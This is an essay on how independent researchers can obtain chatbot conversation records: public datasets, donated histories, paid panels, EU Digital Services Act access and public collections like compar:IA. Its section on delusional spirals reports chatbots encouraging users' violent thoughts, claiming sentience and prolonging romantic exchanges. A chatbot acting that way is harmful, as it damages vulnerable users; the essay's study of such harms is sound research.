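Once a conversation is published, nobody can fully withdraw it. Public AI, a chatbot service that lets users publish individual chats, warns them that deleting copies may be impossible if they change their minds. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators redact data when a user asks. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* has published its own copy of WildChat's fiction conversations, and redacting the original changes neither that copy nor the models developers have already trained on the text.

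Researchers can limit the damage when a published conversation is later withdrawn. Anyone who uses the data from *The Garden of Forking Prompts* has to fetch the text from the official WildChat dataset, so new users should not receive conversations that WildChat has removed. *sharetrawl* drops withdrawn conversations at its next weekly update, erases earlier versions and requires approved researchers to delete their copies when told to. These measures work only for people who follow the rules.

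Published records can also become more revealing later. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* linked WildChat conversations that came from different internet addresses but seemed to be written by the same person. The paper studied how people develop stories, which is fairly harmless, but someone else could use the same method to find out about a particular person who had clicked "OK" years earlier without knowing that anyone would connect the conversations.

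Public datasets also go out of date. *sharetrawl*'s maintainers estimated that these datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months, and the gap has since grown. By December 2026, WildChat's newest conversations were 16 months old. Even the newest conversations are of limited use for studying ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 because later data contained huge spikes of automated requests, such as identical translation prompts.

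The lag is mostly due to cost. WildChat had to pay for the chatbots it offered, and suspended its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of budget. Zheng and colleagues considered quarterly releases, but were looking for sponsors to help pay for them. Share links are much cheaper to collect because the companies have already paid for the conversations. *sharetrawl* has 104,778 conversations from 2026.

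Toxic text is harder to handle. Removing sexual, hateful or violent messages protects people who open the dataset for other reasons, and may spare the writers embarrassment. But *sharetrawl*'s maintainers argue that removing them also limits research into real harms and makes it hard to test monitoring software on realistic cases.

LMSYS-Chat-1M supports their argument. Zheng and colleagues used its flagged messages, which a filter would have removed, to train a small model to detect harmful text. They tested it on 110 messages, most of which were harmful and had been missed by an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool. The small model scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to GPT-4's 0.71, while a newer version of OpenAI's tool scored 0.36. The choice of messages made the test especially hard for OpenAI's tool, but outsiders had still built a usable detector and found specific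 mistakes in OpenAI's.

Filtering also distorts the text that remains. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over WildChat. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of user messages, and adding a second, Detoxify, raised the total to 10.46%. When the researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic. If they had filtered with OpenAI's tool alone, more than 100,000 messages flagged by Detoxify would have stayed in. OpenAI's tool would then have caught nothing when tested on the filtered data, because the only toxic messages left would be ones it had missed. So filtering can make a dataset useless for testing detectors and still leave readers exposed to toxic text. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that erotic and toxic text is still common in WildChat despite its creators' efforts.

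The harmful messages most useful to researchers, such as those about self-harm, are rare. OpenAI's tool classed 88.51% of WildChat's toxic user messages as sexual, while it flagged only 0.05% of messages for self-harm. A filter that removes all flagged text will mostly remove erotica, but it will also remove the few conversations about self-harm. A holder could instead sort flagged text by category and keep the self-harm conversations for approved researchers, since these would also do the most damage to their writers if strangers read them.

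*sharetrawl* shows that researchers can have recent, unfiltered text without fully open publication. Its models labelled 14,998 conversations as harmful, including 783 that involve self-harm and 1,173 that involve jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. To check for missed cases, the maintainers gave a stronger model 2,000 conversations already labelled harmless, and it flagged one. No human has checked the labels, but approved researchers can do so by reading the conversations. Zhao and colleagues also restricted access, on a small scale, by printing one jailbreak prompt in full and offering the others only to people who could justify the request as safety research.

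Restricting access makes applicants wait and requires someone to decide who counts as a researcher. But the arguments about lag and filtering only support making fresh, unfiltered data available, and a well-run application process can provide that to the people who need it.

### Which checks need public text

The case for open publication is much weaker because there are other ways to check a company. Fabio Giglietto, for example, used only published totals to discover that users were missing from Facebook's data. Open datasets are also a poor check on the figures companies publish about themselves. When Anthropic reports how many Claude conversations involve consequential work, researchers cannot use WildChat to check that figure, because WildChat contains different people talking to different models.

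Public conversations are better than private ones for testing methods. Hicke and Tomlinson studied about 12,000 users of Copilot, whose conversations Microsoft cannot release, so they ran the same analysis on the public WildChat dataset and published the code and labels. Readers can now see weaknesses that percentages alone would not show. Two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed only 62% of the time on whether the user's task had been completed. Many chats that the model had marked incomplete contained no real task, such as one in which the user said only "Hi".

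People who used Copilot on more days completed more of their tasks, but in WildChat that pattern stopped at about five days of use. Readers can check the method on WildChat, but for the Copilot result they have to rely on the researchers' account of Microsoft's data.

Open records can also reveal changes in a company's model. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June. They could make this comparison without asking OpenAI, though changes in users' behaviour might also have contributed to the fall.

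For some questions, public text has no good substitute. Researchers who want to compare detectors need to run them on the same conversations. A student or journalist with an unusual idea can test it on public text without the approval of a selection panel, which they might never get. If critics claim that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, readers can check the published exchange themselves. One transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but not to show how often it does.

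Published conversations do little to help researchers estimate how common a harm is or follow one person's decline. A teenager in Adam Raine's position is unlikely to publish a link to the conversations, and WildChat's hashed IP addresses can't be used to follow people who change networks. Vetted critics could do both in a secure research environment, so for these questions, who chooses the critics matters more than whether everyone can read the conversations. If the company picks them or can block their findings, the public still has to trust the company.

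The public part of such an arrangement could be fairly small. Public AI asks for consent one chat at a time and shows users what it will publish before they confirm. Users can also attach a request that AI developers not train on the text, although nothing technically prevents developers from doing so. The service's automatic pseudonym stays the same from chat to chat, so others can connect a user's contributions; choosing "anonymous" makes this harder. With a few thousand recent conversations collected this way, outsiders could test the wording of a question before a company runs it on records they cannot read, but they could not estimate how often anything happens.

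## The case for people donating their own histories to an independent body

A person can give researchers years of private conversations without publishing any of them. Users can download their own histories, so researchers can request records from them rather than from the company. The Center for Humane Technology writes that donation "can ignore the companies entirely." The company can't veto a question it dislikes, and researchers don't have to negotiate a contract with the firm they are studying.

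Nicholas pointed out in 2024 that researchers can also use a browser extension to record consenting users' chats without the company's permission. He wanted lawmakers to protect people who build such tools. *Beyond Red Teaming* (NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, 2023) warns that extensions are expensive to build, barely work on phones and may get researchers sued. The centre asked companies to make donation easier, because every extra step drives some donors away.

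The ordinary export button has since proved good enough for fairly large studies. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, who downloaded their histories and gave them to researchers.

Donors can also supply conversations with competing companies' models, which no single company could do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They then sent 1,000 of the donors' opening messages to a model from each company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 825 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 in response to only 140.

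Researchers can also ask donors questions. If researchers use only the chats to decide who is depressed, and then look for the effects of depression in the same chats, their results will partly reflect the signs they used to decide. A survey or a doctor's diagnosis gives them a separate measure of depression.

### How a donation works

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Article 20 lets them transfer the data they gave the company to another organisation in a machine-readable format. Some other places, such as California, have similar laws. Elsewhere, donors depend on the company offering its export button to everyone, and the company could withdraw it.

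Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, describe CANDOR, a donation system at Georgia Tech. Their examples are Google searches, TikTok and Spotify, but the steps are much the same for chatbots:

1. **Export.** The donor requests the history in the chatbot's settings and downloads it. ChatGPT's export has separate files for the account profile, the conversations, chats shared by link, ratings of answers, and uploaded or generated files.
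2. **Removal.** The donor leaves out the profile file, which contains a name, phone number and email address, and any dates or conversations they want to keep private. Software on the donor's device can also strip names and contact details from the text.
3. **Consent.** The donor agrees to a form that explains who will read the records, for what purpose and for how long. This has to happen before the upload.
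4. **Upload.** The donor sends the files through a personal, encrypted link. CANDOR's public server passes them to an internal one that outsiders can't reach from the internet, then deletes its own copy.
5. **Survey.** The donor answers questions about age, health or whatever else the study needs.
6. **Storage.** The holder files everything under a code and keeps the list that connects codes to people somewhere else.
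7. **Deletion.** The holder erases the raw export once it has a cleaned version, and the rest on a set date or when the donor withdraws, if the terms allow it.

Systems differ most in where they clean the text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026, not the OpenAI paper of that name) studies donated histories from the same four countries and removes names and contact details in the donor's browser. The researchers never receive the names the software detects, but they also lose any words it removes by mistake. CANDOR cleans the text after upload, so its protected server temporarily holds the raw files.

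Some tools remove far more, including Dona, which takes donations of WhatsApp and similar messages but keeps only details such as their times and lengths. Researchers can use those details to study who writes most, but not to see how a chatbot answered someone who mentioned suicide. When donors hold back part of a history, CANDOR records the choice so researchers don't mistake a missing month for a month without chats.

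Many people who are willing to donate never finish. Zhao, Magu and colleagues cite a survey of over 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed to, or about 27% of the whole group. ChatGPT users seem similar. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 crowd workers on Prolific, also 27%, completed a study and donated their history. When the researchers invited those 767 back, they received histories from 425. A repository that relies on donors to update their records would lose many of them each time.

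### *Bowling with ChatGPT*

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of what donated histories can show. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, these people donated 138,231 conversations dating back to December 2022. The conversations contain 825,672 turns, each made up of one message and its reply. Donors earned $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 more for optional files, such as images and the donors' ratings of answers. The researchers did not collect the profile file.

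Karnam and colleagues also looked for comparable people in WildChat, but only 837 of the 2.6 million users in its extended version met the same conditions. In a sample of 300 of them, conversations averaged 2.6 turns and users were active over 333 days, compared with 6.0 turns and 714 days for the donors. Unlike WildChat's users, the donors had written most of their messages before they heard of the study.

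GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 50. It was right 72% of the time about how the user was treating ChatGPT, 79% about whether the user had disclosed personal data, and 75% about whether the user had followed a suggestion. All three behaviours increased after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024:

| Measure | Before GPT-4o | Later |
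|---|---|---|
| Users who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Average share of a user's turns in which they did so | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Users who disclosed personal data | 60–70% | over 90% |
| Conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion | about 11% | almost 50% |

By mid-2025, most users had at least one companion-like exchange a month, but such exchanges were still under a tenth of their turns (first two rows). Someone who starts using ChatGPT more for everything is also more likely to have at least one. Roleplay made up 43% of companion use, and it may be closer to writing fiction than to friendship. People disclosed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18–20% when they used ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant.

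The jump in followed suggestions also needs careful reading, because longer conversations may explain part of it. If a user follows a suggestion in one turn out of ten, a three-turn conversation has a 27% chance of containing at least one such turn, and a six-turn conversation has a 47% chance. Conversations with followed suggestions did get longer after GPT-4o, although the suggestions may be what kept people talking. The researchers also counted a user as following a suggestion when the user simply answered ChatGPT's request for more information, and asking for that information is often just good service.

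Despite these doubts, outsiders learned how individuals' use changed over nearly three years, which they could not have learned from Anthropic's pilot or most of WildChat.

The research team stores the histories on secure servers, does not share them with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end. This protects donors well, but nobody outside the team can check the labels against the text, and after deletion the team won't be able to either. The team used OpenAI's own model to label the histories, reasoning that OpenAI already had these conversations. That is a fair argument for ChatGPT histories, but it would not apply to chats with Claude.

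Overlapping teams have reused the donations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines what ChatGPT had stored in its memory about the donors, and Amani and colleagues added ten more ChatGPT users for their study of web search. Their collection has more users but about 135,000 fewer turns than the original, though both papers define a turn in the same way. The teams probably processed the files differently. A lasting repository would keep one documented version, so that outsiders could trace such a difference.

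### Paid panels and people who report harm

Researchers can also get histories from a company that recruits and pays contributors. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used data from Measure Protocol, which supplied over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper examined 84,000 conversations about health and money for signs of confusion, such as a user repeating a question. Only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini.

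The panel had nearly nine times as many people as *Bowling with ChatGPT*, and the researchers did not have to build a donation website or handle participants' names. However, the data covered only July to October 2025, which is too short a period to follow slow changes. A commercial provider is independent of the AI companies, but it has its own business interests and decides whom to recruit and which customers to serve.

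General samples like these contain few people in crisis. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to delusional users, notes that existing general-use datasets don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some users or relatives answered a public appeal. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group that had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs.

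The logs contain 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person. A Gemini model labelled them using 28 categories that the researchers developed by reading the logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest.

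These percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users, because the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. It is useful because it shows what the chatbots actually said, which researchers can turn into realistic tests.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 written accounts of harm provided by the Human Line Project, about half of them from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102. The accounts mention hospital admissions and lost jobs, which a chat log may never show, but the researchers had no chat logs and so couldn't check what the chatbot had said. A repository could hold both a written account and chat logs for the same person, if that person agreed.

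*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also cites an unpublished dataset from the Human Line Project. The same people may appear in more than one of these three studies, so the studies may not be independent confirmations. The project has found people whom university recruiters would struggle to reach, and they probably trust it more than they would a stranger asking them to upload their conversations. But all three studies miss people who were harmed and never looked for a support group.

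### What a permanent holder would look like

Each of these collections serves one team or a few collaborators, or belongs to a seller. Someone with a new question usually has to recruit donors again. Medicine has two longer-lasting models. UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic, lifestyle and health data from half a million British volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere use it. The European Genome-phenome Archive stores genetic and health data from thousands of studies and releases it only on the terms participants agreed to.

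UK Biobank recruited its own volunteers and itself handles applications to use their data. This approach would suit a new group of donors who agree to one set of rules from the start. At the genome archive, the institution that deposited a dataset normally decides who may use it, through a data access committee. That would suit the histories that universities already hold, provided the original consent forms allow it.

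An access committee would review each application to use the conversations and publish its decisions. Donors and security specialists should sit on it, and no AI company should have a seat or a veto. The committee would approve particular purposes, such as measuring how chatbots respond to self-harm, and refuse others, such as advertising or setting insurance prices.

Approved researchers would work in a secure environment with no internet connection. They couldn't send the conversations to a commercial AI model, so the holder would have to run downloadable models on its own machines.

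Staff would check every table, chart and quotation before releasing it. *How People Use ChatGPT* has sensible rules for quotations. It paraphrases every example, removes exact ages, sums of money, drug names and places, and avoids rare combinations of traits. Anyone who broke the rules would lose access, and so would their institution, which would give universities a reason to supervise their staff.

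UK Biobank had a contract and an approval process, but in April 2026 it found three listings of its data on a shopping site owned by Alibaba. At least one appeared to cover all 500,000 participants, according to The Next Web. The data had gone to researchers at three approved institutions in China, and no hacking was involved. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* quotes the chief executive, Rory Collins, as saying that Alibaba removed the listings before any sale.

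The UK health data listed for sale on Alibaba contained no names or addresses, but UK Biobank has warned that people who post their family trees online could be identified if someone cross-references those trees with the data (Insurance Journal, *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach*, 2026). Conversation histories would be easier to match, because people describe their own jobs, illnesses and relatives in them.

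UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and then closed its research platform to everyone while it introduced a strict limit on the size of files researchers could export. It also planned daily checks of exports and referred itself to the UK's data protection regulator, according to TechRepublic's *UK Biobank Data of 500K Listed for Sale in China*.

A size limit on exports would do little to protect conversations. At 500 characters a message, 20,000 messages take up about 10 megabytes, roughly as much as a few phone photos. A researcher could take out one person's entire history in a file too small to attract attention, so the holder would have to block all exports of raw text.

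Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that a holder must keep supervising researchers after approving them. UK Biobank seems to have accepted this. In November it announced a staged reopening, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions, closer monitoring and tougher penalties, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about what they will be able to take off the platform. So a few people's misconduct disrupted research around the world for more than half a year.

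UK Biobank's lapse is a reason to copy its newer rules. It doesn't cancel out the charity's main achievement of getting half a million people to trust one independent body with their medical and genetic data.

### Cost, small samples and export formats

At the rates in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paying 30,000 donors $7 each for a conversation history and a survey would cost $210,000 before recruitment fees. Security, lawyers, and staff to review applications and outputs would probably cost far more, and the holder would have to keep paying for them as long as the records existed.

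A permanent store needs tens of thousands of donors because small samples miss uncommon harms. If a problem affects one user in 100, researchers need about 300 donors for a 95% chance of including at least one person affected. If it affects one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 donors for the same chance. If 27% of people who start a donation complete it, the holder has to recruit about 110,000 people to get that many. Even then, donors may differ from other users in ways that a larger sample would not correct.

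Samples also shrink once researchers screen the donations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) starts with 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. After the researchers removed very short transcripts and roleplay unconnected to the user's real life, 145 remained.

Donation still depends partly on the companies, because they design the export files. Zhao, Magu and colleagues warn that platforms name and arrange their data differently and can change the format at any time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, for example, found ChatGPT's memories of its users by searching the exports for messages to an internal tool called "bio". If OpenAI renamed the tool or left those messages out, the method would stop working.

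Exported files may never include some important details. Karnam and colleagues mention no moderation scores like those in the Raine case in their description of the ChatGPT export. The Character.AI transcripts lacked the settings that users had given their characters, so researchers could not tell whether a troubling reply came from the company's model or from a user's instructions. Researchers still have to get such details from the company. A large holder could at least spot format changes quickly, tell other researchers and complain to regulators, which a small lab would struggle to do.

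Money from AI companies is hard to avoid in this field. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and computing credits from OpenAI and Google, two members of Morrin's team have OpenAI funding for other work, and Amani's team includes a Microsoft employee. These ties don't appear to have softened the results, and Moore and colleagues published some of the most damaging findings about chatbots so far. But a single study can continue after losing a funder, while a repository with permanent staff may become cautious if one company pays most of their salaries.

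### Universities, charities, archives and cooperatives

| Holder | Money | Expertise | Liability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Grants that usually last a few years | Researchers, ethics boards and computing staff | Can afford lawyers, but may stop a risky project | Academics can publish freely, though AI companies may fund their work |
| Charity created for this purpose | Has to raise its own | Has to hire staff | One large claim could ruin it | Can refuse company money, but still needs funders |
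| Data archive | Often has long-term public funding | Strong on storage and access, weaker on chatbots | Has standard contracts and procedures | Has little stake in the findings, but depositors may control access |
| User cooperative | Small fees from members, plus grants | Has to buy most of it | Members may not be able to cover a large claim | Donors elect the board |

A university is the best place for a pilot because it already has an ethics board, secure computers and people who know how to recruit participants. It is less suited to holding a collection permanently. CANDOR, for instance, organises its data and access by study, and how long it keeps each study's raw files depends on that study's rules. This is good practice for a single project, but it leaves no one responsible for maintaining a shared collection after the researchers move on.

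A cooperative gives donors the most control, because they could vote out a board that approved a use they disliked. But most members would probably not vote, so a small organised group, such as company employees or campaigners, could win elections. The members would also have to pay for security that a hospital or university already has.

The strongest option for a lasting store is a charity with no other purpose, like UK Biobank, that pays an experienced archive or university to run the computers. It would need an endowment or several funders, with a cap on how much each could give, and insurance before it accepted its first conversation history. People who donated their histories could elect some of the trustees, which would give them much of the influence that members of a cooperative have without making them run the organisation. An existing campaign group would be a poor choice even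 if it had the money. If the Center for Humane Technology ran the store, AI companies would point to its role in the Raine case and dismiss alarming results. A store controlled by OpenAI would have a similar problem, because critics would dismiss any reassuring results.

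## The case for access required by law or a store run by a public body

Data donation and company programmes both depend on what the companies choose to offer. Supporters of legal access think social media has already shown the risk that companies will withdraw it. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. A company that dislikes a line of research can also hinder it without refusing openly, by narrowing the question, taking months over the review or declining to run a second round.

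A legal duty would also help companies willing to share. The Center for Humane Technology notes that some may hold back because their competitors aren't sharing, and a duty on all of them would remove that worry. The duty would bring in conversations from people who would never donate them, such as a teenager hiding a crisis from his parents.

The law can require companies to give researchers access to their data, or it can put a public body in charge of running a separate store. The European Union has tried the first approach with large online platforms, and France runs a small version of the second.

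### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Before the Act, platforms gave researchers this kind of data only voluntarily, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

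Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the service. For a chatbot that is little more than shared links. Private conversations would come under Article 40(4), which covers non-public data. The procedure for it is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of detailed rules that supplements the Act:

1. **Catalogue.** The company publishes a description of the data it holds. Researchers can also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.
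2. **Application.** Researchers apply through an EU website. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The project has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to mental well-being, or what the company does about those risks.
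3. **Decision.** The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but its assessment is only preliminary.
4. **Request.** If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with start and end dates and the conditions of access. It can insist on a secure research environment, which the company or a third party may run.
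5. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to rule. Commercial concerns may change how researchers see the data, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse.
6. **Mediation.** A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, which can take up to 65 working days. The regulator doesn't have to take part. Either side can go to court at any point.

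If every stage ran to its limit, a researcher would wait nearly eight months, without counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits.

The company's legal ground for handing over personal data is its duty under the Act, so it doesn't need its users' consent. Researchers can therefore draw a random sample of all users, which is the main advantage over donation. The lack of consent is also why the vetting has to be strict. But Article 40 only opens one company's records to one project until a set date, and the next team has to make its own application, so it doesn't create a repository.

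### Whether it reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot on the list. The Commission's July list included neither Claude nor the Gemini app. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal summary updated on 18 October, lists the August additions as the most recent.

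OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody could have used Article 40 to get ChatGPT conversations by early December 2026. Applications will go to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which handles all designated services based there, as its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Once the regulator issues a reasoned request, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's official updated text, requires the company to provide the data.

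Researchers have had little success with other companies so far. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators still had not approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

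One account conflicts with Weller's. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it has requested access, so Weller's account is more likely to be right. The request is the closest to chatbot research so far, though it concerns how many people still click through to websites, not what anyone typed.

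The Irish regulator will also have to decide whether Article 40 covers ordinary chats. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the regulator disagrees, researchers may get only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which would leave out many of the most personal ones. A companion chatbot that never searches the web wouldn't be a search engine, so Article 40 wouldn't cover it unless it also let users publish to the public.

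### What US laws ask for

The main American measures of 2025 require companies to provide statistics, incident reports or internal documents. California's SB 243, as passed that October, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office must publish the data.

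A count of referrals protects privacy well but is hard to interpret. If referrals double, the company may have more users, more users in distress or a more sensitive detector. The count also leaves out every case in which the chatbot should have referred someone and didn't, such as the one alleged in the Raine case.

Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These are events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so a chatbot that slowly worsens a user's delusions would not normally qualify.

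In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The agency can demand far more than a yearly count, but the answers go to its own staff. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. None of these measures gives outside researchers a right to see conversations.

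### Sending the question to the records

The US Food and Drug Administration gets better answers from its Sentinel System than it would from a yearly report, without collecting anyone's records. Congress told the agency in 2007 to build a system to spot drug risks using existing health data. Hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records on their own computers but arrange them in the same format. When the agency wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, a coordinating centre sends the same program to all of them. Each runs it, checks the output and sends back counts, which the centre combines.

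The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared query system of this kind. But OpenAI would be counting the failures of its own product, while the hospitals in Sentinel don't make the drugs under study. The companies would also need software to judge from the text whether a user is suicidal, because conversations lack the standard codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses.

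Suppose a regulator asks three companies how often users say they are thinking about suicide, and how often the chatbot fails to point them to help. Everyone first has to agree on which messages count. A song lyric or a history essay about suicide shouldn't, but a teenager's question "for a friend" perhaps should. The regulator also has to decide whether one mention of a helpline early in a long conversation is enough, and which accounts and dates to include.

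The rate also depends on whether companies count users or conversations. Two companies might each have 1,000 distressed users per million in a given week, each of whom mentions suicide in one conversation. If users average five conversations a week with the first chatbot and 20 with the second, the rate per conversation is 0.02% at the first and 0.005% at the second. The first looks four times worse, although the same share of users is in distress at both. Counting users avoids this, but someone who uses both chatbots will be counted twice, because neither company can see the other's accounts.

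Even with identical definitions, the companies' detectors will make different mistakes. The share of conversations that a detector flags includes false alarms and leaves out the cases it misses. If auditors measure both errors, they can recover the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Here is an invented example:

| | Company A | Company B |
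|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations flagged | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| Share of real cases caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| True rate | 0.17% | 0.30% |

Company A reports the higher figure, but Company B has almost twice as many real cases. Without an audit, Company B would benefit from having a poor detector.

The audit would take a lot of work because only about 12 in 10,000 of Company B's unflagged conversations would be real cases, so auditors would have to read thousands of harmless ones to estimate what the detector misses. They could save time by reading more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged. The regulator could also give every company the same detector, but it might still do worse at one company, for example because more of that company's users write in other languages. Someone would also have to check that each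 company's records didn't leave out a group of users, as Social Science One's data did.

Hospitals and insurers take part in Sentinel under contract. An AI company has less reason to volunteer for a comparison it might lose, so the law would probably have to require companies to run shared queries. Researchers could still only use the system to answer questions somebody had thought to ask, and they would have to read conversations to discover a new kind of harm.

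### compar:IA, a public collection in France

The French government already collects and publishes people's conversations with AI models. Its website compar:IA, run by the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate, opened in October 2024. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and vote for the better model. The site then names the models and estimates the energy their answers used.

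The government wanted to teach the public about AI and to gather French text, which is scarce in AI training data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from over 300,000 visitors. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

Visitors don't need an account, but they must tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. Before publication, a model checks each conversation for personal information. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation instead of redacting it. This removes about 5% of conversations. Anyone who spots something the model missed can report it through a public form. The team publishes the rest under an open licence on the government's data portal and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. It also keeps the unfiltered version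 on Hugging Face, for approved research only.

Dropping whole conversations is safer than trying to clean them, but it probably removes many in which people discuss their own lives. Safety researchers would need the restricted version to study those conversations.

By February, 778 people had asked for access to the data on Hugging Face. Of the 25 who answered a survey about how they used it, eight mostly trained models, six did research and five tested models. The government also uses the votes to publish a ranking of AI models, and the startup Bunka.ai has mapped what people talk about.

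compar:IA shows that a state can collect conversations on a large scale without asking who people are. But they are not user-native, because people visit the site to compare models, and Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages short test questions. Schools use the site heavily, and visitors who know that their words may be published tend to avoid confidential matters. The site records no ages or occupations and gives visitors only short-lived session codes, so researchers can't follow anyone over months. It protects people mainly by not collecting what a study of long-term harm would need.

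### Surveillance, politics, secrets and enforcement

Critics worry most about giving the state a new way to read people's private conversations. Many people tell a chatbot things they would never tell an official, and a later government might want to know who had asked about abortion, drugs or protests. This is a serious objection to a ministry that stores transcripts. It is a weaker objection to Article 40, under which the company sends conversations to researchers and the regulator handles only the paperwork. It is weaker still against shared queries, which produce only counts. Designation gives the Commission powers to investigate ChatGPT, but it would have those powers whether or not researchers had access.

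Officials could also favour questions that suit the government. A minister who wants to restrict chatbots would welcome studies of harm to children, but might be less interested in studies of how well the restrictions work. Under Article 40, researchers choose their own questions, and the regulator must give reasons for a refusal and publish an overview of each request it approves. It would help if regulators also published their refusals, so that outsiders could see whether they kept rejecting requests on certain topics.

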